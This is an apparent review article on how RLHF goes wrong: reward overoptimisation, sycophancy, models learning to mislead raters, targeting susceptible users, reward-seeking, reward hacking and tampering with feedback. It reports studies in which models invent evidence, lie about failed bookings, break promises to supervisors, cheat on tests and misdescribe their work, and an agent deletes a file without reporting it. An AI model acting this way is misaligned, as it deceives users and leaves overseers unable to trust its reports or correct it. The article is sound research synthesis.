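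Random noise in the scores would not by itself explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, higher scores still mean higher quality on average. When the two have equal variance, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* lists noisy labels as a cause, along with biases towards length and style, but on this argument simple noise would only slow the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps adding points for length well past the point where it helps.

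Later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 15 datasets and found that responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in its internal representation, far from the starting model's responses.

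Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, though log M did almost as well at 99.0%. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. In their model, the KL divergence worth allowing grows in step with log M, which roughly doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%.

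These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the rater it learned from. If the rater's own choices were tilted, optimising towards that tilt would raise the gold score too. In the 62 to 38 example, if the gold model had the experts' preference built in, its scores would show steady improvement all the way to 93%. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

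### Tilts in real preference data

Some verbal habits of chatbots may have started as slight preferences among raters. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) raised this possibility after tests with Llama models. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) then identified words that models trained on human feedback use much more than models without that training, and showed that people prefer texts with many of these words to texts with few. This finding fits the theorem but doesn't establish that the raters who trained those models shared the preference.

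Raters may also favour whatever sounds typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer responses to which base models give a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. The closed-form solution shows that this preference would make the policy more conventional without anyone asking for it. If the reward includes c × log π_base(y|x), training raises every base probability to the power 1 + cβ and then rescales. With c at 0.5 and β at 4, a phrasing that the base policy used 60% of the time, against 40% for its only alternative, rises to 77%.

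A tilt can also grow before policy training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer, and compared reward models' scores for the original and altered versions. It concludes that the usual pipeline turns subtle quirks in the data into distorted preferences. The reward gap in the theorem may therefore already be larger than the raters' choices justify.

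### Agreeing with a user's false belief

Shapira and colleagues developed their theory to explain *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic response confirms this false belief instead of correcting it.

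The first experiment measured how often reward models favour agreement. Its questions came from an existing sycophancy test built on general-knowledge and reasoning datasets, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

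For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of their size.

Next, the researchers sorted the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

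The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the tilt measured on one set of responses predicted how selection would affect another model's responses. The 30% to 40% figure is less secure, because the two sets of instructions also produced different styles, and a reward model may have given higher scores for an encouraging tone or a certain length rather than for agreement itself. Some prompts are also odd tests of a false belief, such as one in which the user asks the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. The comparison of the two Llama versions is weaker still, since many things can change between two public checkpoints.

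None of this measures how much human raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant. They suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are part of the cause, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues do not test this conjecture, but it matters for expert feedback, because a developer may well ask specialists to write questions from their own practice and then rate the replies.

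### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one, as measured by KL divergence, that is no more sycophantic than the base policy. For each prompt the answer is

λ = max( 0, (1/β) × log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and other responses. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), which makes it equal to m₀, and the change in share is then zero. If agreement was not going to increase anyway, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The penalty is the same for all agreeing responses, so the policy still learns which of them are better written or more useful.

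For confident wording in the 62 to 38 example, λ would be 0.49 at every β, and the share would stay at 20%. With the outstanding hedged answers included, λ would be 0.31 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising on average.

They proved that this is the smallest sufficient correction but did not train a policy with it. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal. Whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of training is untested.

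The penalty also depends on a detector that recognises agreement and on someone who knows which beliefs are false. Users often only imply their beliefs, and a response can mildly endorse a belief without explicitly agreeing. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit it by agreeing in ways the detector misses.

Holding a trait at the base policy's level makes sense for false beliefs, where any increase is bad. It makes less sense when experts disagree for good reasons. If they split 62 to 38 over confident wording, the base policy's rate of 20% is no more faithful to their views than the optimised policy's 93%, and someone has to decide what share of responses should be worded confidently.

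Above all, a developer can penalise only a trait that someone has already identified. Agreement with false beliefs is known as sycophancy, and tests for it exist. But readers noticed the overuse of "delve" only after chatbots were already in use, and a specialist panel's shared habits of wording may be much harder for outsiders to spot.

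## How trained models come to exploit the people and graders who judge them

Raters prefer confident wording even before training starts, so the policy can exploit this preference just by writing more confidently. Training can also produce responses that lead raters into mistakes they would not otherwise have made. The robot hand did this by blocking the camera's view. A language model can mislead raters in more ways, because it can vary its evidence, its tone and what it leaves out.

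*Feedback gaming* is winning approval by exploiting a rater's beliefs, weaknesses or limited view instead of doing the task better. It requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raters approve. In more elaborate forms, the model may use information about its situation to treat susceptible users differently from others, or to adjust its behaviour to what it predicts its grader will reward.

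### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fairly ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers so they could check raters' approval against correctness.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the raters were ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and were not told whether an answer came from before or after training.

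The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For programming there were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

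| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. If about half of the answers were correct, J (the share of good answers that raters approve minus the share of bad answers they approve) fell from 0.14 to −0.17. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, a second round of training on these raters' verdicts would then have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

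Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result can't be explained by a few gullible raters. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Before training, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to see through. Some started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and the rater gave those figures as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on their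 tests instead of following the code. One program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less. On the reading task, the arguments no longer affected the reward, and raters often found them unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. This suggests that the model learned to mislead because the reward was flawed, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

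The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than chance on the RLHF model, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's published code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. They scored each argument using only its text, the question and the two answers, so they could reward persuasiveness but could not check correctness. During training, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking the information needed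 to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the setting with general comparisons, using full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy rose little above chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

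Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that limited information is part of a realistic test of human evaluation. Many raters do work with limited information, but the raters in this study had the passage, and the reward model that stood in for people did not. The control doesn't answer the objection either. It shows that a perfect reward works, which nobody disputed, but not how an ordinary reward model would have performed with the full passage.

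The critics did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. People did approve more wrong answers after this training, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead attentive raters, but weak evidence of how often standard RLHF has this effect. Going by the critique, we should expect the effect when neither the policy nor the reward model is given the information needed to tell right from wrong. Missing information is a bug in a reading test, but it may be common in expert feedback, because physicians often judge advice to patients whose history is missing, and a lawyer may have no time to open the cases that a memo cites.

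### What a rater cannot see

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. They assumed that raters make the best estimate they can from what they do see. Averaged over everything a policy does, the raters' estimate of its value is then

estimate = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Training finds the policy with the highest estimated value. If another policy has a higher true value, the trained policy's value must have been overestimated by more than the other's, underestimated by less, or both.

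In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes its work look better than it is, so raters overestimate it more. One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs software and redirects the error messages so that the log looks clean. In *overjustification*, the policy sacrifices some real value to show raters good work they would otherwise miss, which can make them underestimate it less. For example, a medical answer could describe at length every diagnosis the model considered and rejected, which reassures the physician who rates it but buries the advice for the patient.

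More careful raters would not solve this, because the argument already assumes that raters draw the best conclusions from what they see. The result identifies the two ways training can go wrong but does not establish how large the loss is, which depends on what is hidden and how easily the policy can change what raters see.

### Targeting the users who can be swayed

A chatbot that books flights can easily engage in deceptive inflation because the user does not see whether the booking went through. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes flight booking as one of its four situations. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, so that dispute is about one experiment, not about whether feedback gaming happens.

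Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the model on the ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, agreeing with extreme political views and encouraging people to act on harmful impulses.

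In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only some users susceptible in conversations resembling therapy. Each conversation began with background on the user, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It hinted that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the background did not describe susceptible users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

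The formula for the optimal policy shows why having few susceptible users offers so little protection. It sets the probabilities separately for each input x, which here includes the user's background. Suppose that encouraging a drug habit raises the reward by 1 point with susceptible users and lowers it by 1 point with everyone else, and that the base policy does it 1% of the time. If the policy can't tell users apart, encouragement lowers the reward by 0.96 points on average, and training removes it. If the policy can tell them apart, then at β = 8 it encourages susceptible users 97% of the time and the others almost never. The 2% share of susceptible users doesn't enter into this second calculation, and in practice it matters only because a smaller group supplies fewer examples to learn from.

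### Safeguards that hid the problem

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. A likely reason for the difference is that the safety data taught good behaviour in general situations, while the ratings kept rewarding bad behaviour in particular ones.

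The public tests often missed the harm, even in models trained entirely on susceptible users. With 2% susceptible users, the trained model scored no differently from the original because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped more, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user still never learned of the error, and the filter did not flag these conversations. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline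 ones that remained.

The main limitation of the experiment is that it involved no real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward terrible advice, and they describe one of their four situations, in which users ask whether to try something harmful, as unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users would give a thumbs-up to a response that encouraged a drug habit. But the finding about the 2% means that few such users are needed for the behaviour to emerge. The behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

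### Could a model target the experts on a panel?

Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. Training then favours only tricks that work on average across raters. They note an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves and so reveal something about themselves to the model.

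Expert panels probably have more exceptions, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose that cardiologists are impressed by answers that name clinical trials, which they have no time to look up, and add 1 point to the reward, while other physicians find the names distracting and subtract half a point. If a tenth of the panel are cardiologists and anyone may judge any answer, naming trials lowers the reward by about 0.35 points on average, and the policy learns not to do it. If the developer sends 90% of heart questions to cardiologists, naming trials on those questions raises the reward by about 0.85 points, so the policy would name trials only in its answers about hearts.

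The reward model only has to learn that trial names go with approval when the question is about the heart; neither it nor the policy needs to identify the raters. Other cues could work equally well, such as a reference to one country's treatment guidelines or, when specialists write their own questions, a specialist's style of writing. Small panels make this worse because one person may judge every answer on a topic. If psychiatrist C alone had rated the answers about self-harm in the study by Jafari and colleagues, a model trained on those ratings would probably have learned to add a disclaimer to answers on that topic in particular.

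Developers send heart questions to cardiologists for their expertise, and a policy that learns cardiologists' sound standards is doing what the developer wants. Adapting to the likely rater would therefore not always be gaming. It becomes a danger when raters have different weaknesses and the policy can tell from the question which weaknesses the rater is likely to have.

### Users and experts disagree about GPT-4o

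User ratings and expert opinion conflicted in a deployed system when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

In May 2025, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check specifically for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the positive results. It later called this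 the wrong decision.

The users may have been right about what they liked, and nothing in the account suggests that the model singled out susceptible people. The case looks more like a slight preference for agreement growing, as the covariance theorem predicts, than like the targeting in the simulations. It does show how a large number of user ratings can outweigh an expert objection expressed as a feeling. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment reflects normal training, accept that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in production systems.

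### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

The models in these experiments could have learned to game feedback by repeating what had earned approval, without any notion of being graded. A more capable model may form beliefs about its grader and act on them, including in situations that were not in its training.

*Reward-seeking* is behaviour that changes with what the model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" for any process that scores or checks the model, such as a reward model in training, an automated test or a monitor in deployment. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to name a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

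*Reward hacking* is another name for specification gaming. It can occur without reward-seeking, as with the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners, or a coding model that marks difficult tests to be skipped out of habit. The companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that a reward-seeking model can also behave well while it believes that its grader rewards good behaviour. This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model trying to do the task and one seeking the grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

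### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because capable models often recognised that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

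They instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if the belief were true. The documents describe what the grader or the developer prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour.

Most of the experiments concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. Another copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is

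gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, leadership wants loops) − R(grader wants loops, leadership wants comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs in which the copy uses comprehensions. A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero. One that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

The documents must state both preferences because a model may infer one from the other. In early experiments, the researchers planted only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. When the documents state that the grader's and the leadership's preferences conflict, a model can no longer assume that pleasing one will please the other.

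The researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already did so before the training. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

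### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The average grader gap over 14 sets of coding tasks rose from the earliest version to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the gap changed comparatively little. The grader gap clearly rose on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer exercises that resemble real programming work.

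The choice of quotation marks or loops is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The models then faced a programming task that they could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, they had to promise a supervisor that they would never use it.

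| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The log-odds column compares the logarithms of the odds, which is fairer when one rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. On either scale, the late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

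The late version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed very little, and almost the whole gap comes from the model becoming more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. The model could evidently keep its word, but its honesty depended on the grader, even though the leadership in those same documents wanted the task finished. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

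### How far to trust the measurement

The main criticism of the method is that it draws conclusions about the original model from measurements of an altered copy. Højmark's team raise this themselves in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*. Training on 20 million tokens of invented documents might do more than change a belief, and could, for example, undo some of the model's earlier training. The team did not run the obvious check, which is to compare the two models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

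Planted beliefs can also have odd effects. The team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase its knowledge if it scored too well on a test. The altered model sometimes believed they had already done so, and deliberately did badly because it thought it was no longer clever enough. In other cases, a model could state the planted facts when asked but did not recall them during a task. A small gap may therefore mean only that the documents failed to plant a belief the model recalls during the task.

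The comparison between early and late versions of o3 is more convincing than any single gap. Both versions read the same documents, so a flaw in the documents would not by itself explain why the gap grew. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations, including longer reasoning in later versions, and found none that accounted for the growth.

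This evidence comes from a single training run, measured mostly on short tasks, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a public model would receive. The graders were also automated and scored code. A reward model fitted to physicians' judgments is a grader too, so a policy could form beliefs about what it rewards, but it is unknown whether training on expert feedback makes a model more reward-seeking.

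### Do newer models game less?

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in mid-2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described systems from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they apparently knew that users did not want them to behave this way. Højmark and colleagues report that a year later METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that exploits were becoming longer and more complex. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model the institute had checked for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably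 report it.

The newest figures are much lower for some developers. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the test 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

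If Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, 0.8% is one run out of 125, and the lead over the Claude models is about four runs. That difference is too small to rank the best models, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance. The test measures how agents handle flawed tasks and scoring programs, so a model that does well on it could still mislead a physician who has only three minutes to judge its answer.

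Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A reminder about behaviour might make any model more careful. Peralice also calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment.

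On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models scored the same on Gray Swan's test. At first, peralice thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable's runs as cheating, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded so honest. When peralice looked more closely, the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did.

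## How the agent or an expert can steer what is learned

Steering changes what later training rewards. It goes further than misleading raters, which earns a policy undeserved credit but leaves the raters' standards unchanged. An agent can steer if its actions affect which experts give feedback or what they judge. An expert can steer by reporting preferences they do not hold.

### An agent that picks whom to consult

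Suppose a medical agent must learn what counts as good care for patients with slightly raised blood pressure. It can ask a cardiologist, who favours tablets, or a family doctor, who favours exercise and less salt, and it adopts the standard of whichever doctor it asks. The agent can earn 10 points by the cardiologist's standard, because tablets work for nearly everyone who takes them, but only 1 point by the family doctor's, because few patients keep up the exercise. An agent that maximises its final score will therefore ask the cardiologist, and in effect choose its own objective, even though both doctors are honest.

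Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse the same problem in a story about a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. They treat learning as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed. Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities gives the expected reward function, e(h). The learning process is *unriggable* if

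Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The sum runs over all complete histories, and P(h | π) is the chance that π leads to h. The same must hold from any later point in the interaction. An agent can still learn from asking, but it cannot expect in advance to push its objective in a particular direction.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control settle which reward is right. Let w be one way the world might be, including what each doctor would say. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | w) such that

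P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but not the other way round. Whether the two doctors meet these conditions depends on what the agent believes before it asks:

| The agent's belief | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
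| The cardiologist will say tablets and the family doctor exercise | No | No |
| Each doctor is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The doctors agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |

With the second belief, each doctor is equally likely to name either standard, so the agent can't expect to gain by choosing which doctor to ask. But no fixed probabilities P(R | w) are consistent with what the agent would learn. In the world where the cardiologist would say tablets and the family doctor would say exercise, asking the cardiologist makes the agent certain of the tablets standard, so that standard must have probability 1. Asking the family doctor makes the agent certain of the exercise standard, so that one must have probability 1 too, which is impossible because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

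The same contradiction arises whenever the doctors might disagree. If experts hold different standards for good reasons, an agent that adopts the view of whoever answers is always influenceable. A different rule avoids this, but it requires the developer to choose how much weight each doctor's standard carries. Suppose the developer weights them equally. With the second belief, an agent that hears "tablets" from the cardiologist should then give the tablets standard a probability of 75%, since the family doctor may or may not agree. The agent now treats the answer as evidence about the panel, so the choice of doctor no longer determines the objective.

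### What an agent gives up to steer

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a policy even when another would certainly do better by every standard the agent might learn. Suppose consulting the cardiologist delays treatment and lowers the score by one point by either standard. The agent still consults the cardiologist, because it then gets 9 points instead of the 1 point it would get after asking the family doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never has this flaw.

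Unriggable processes have their own problems if the agent can influence them. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

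Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money earned 10 points if banker was the right career, reaching the stethoscope earned 1 if doctor was, and every step lost 0.1. The researchers took the mother's opinion as correct. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to the mother for an answer it could already predict before collecting the money. It scored 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, because without an answer it could keep treating the two careers as equally likely to be right. It took the money and valued the result at 4.9 points, but scored −0.1 by the parents' standard. A medical agent with the same incentive might skip a consultation if it could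 predict that the result would lower its expected score.

Their remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling the agent to maximise whatever reward people would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what people would have written. On the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother. For a panel, it could be a rota drawn up before training begins. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent runs will be riggable, so developers would have to settle the details in advance. This is difficult because experts often discover what they care about only when they see a trained model's answers.

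### The policy writes the answers that experts compare

Within one round of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed, so training gives the policy no incentive to steer it unless the policy is already reward-seeking. But the policy writes the answers that experts compare, and this alone can change what the reward model learns. When the 100 psychiatrists compared three replies to a lonely person, which reply won depended on how often the policy wrote the one that everyone thought was worse than one of the others.

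In an extreme case, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that did not, in roughly equal numbers. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41% of these pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

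When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word along with the quality. Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. When the researchers replaced the keyword with brand promotion, sexist claims or concern for the model's own survival, selecting the best of several answers made those more common too.

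Existing remedies reduced the problem but also limited gains in quality. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features held the share of answers mentioning AI to 59% and 67%, but the answers improved much less. Collecting new comparisons over repeated rounds suppressed these mentions by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link between quality and keyword into the model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Even when the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. In expert feedback, quality could be linked to one school of medicine. If a base policy writes its clearest advice in the style of one country's guidelines, physicians will keep choosing that advice for its clarity, and the reward model may learn to prefer the guidelines.

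### Asking about an action the agent did not take

An agent that acts in the world can also interfere with the person or device that delivers its feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to make this unprofitable. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the approval of its next action. The method for each step is:

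1. The agent observes the situation s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy: an action a to take and an action k to ask about.
3. It takes a, and the supervisor scores k.
4. Training changes the probability of k, not a, according to the score that arrives.

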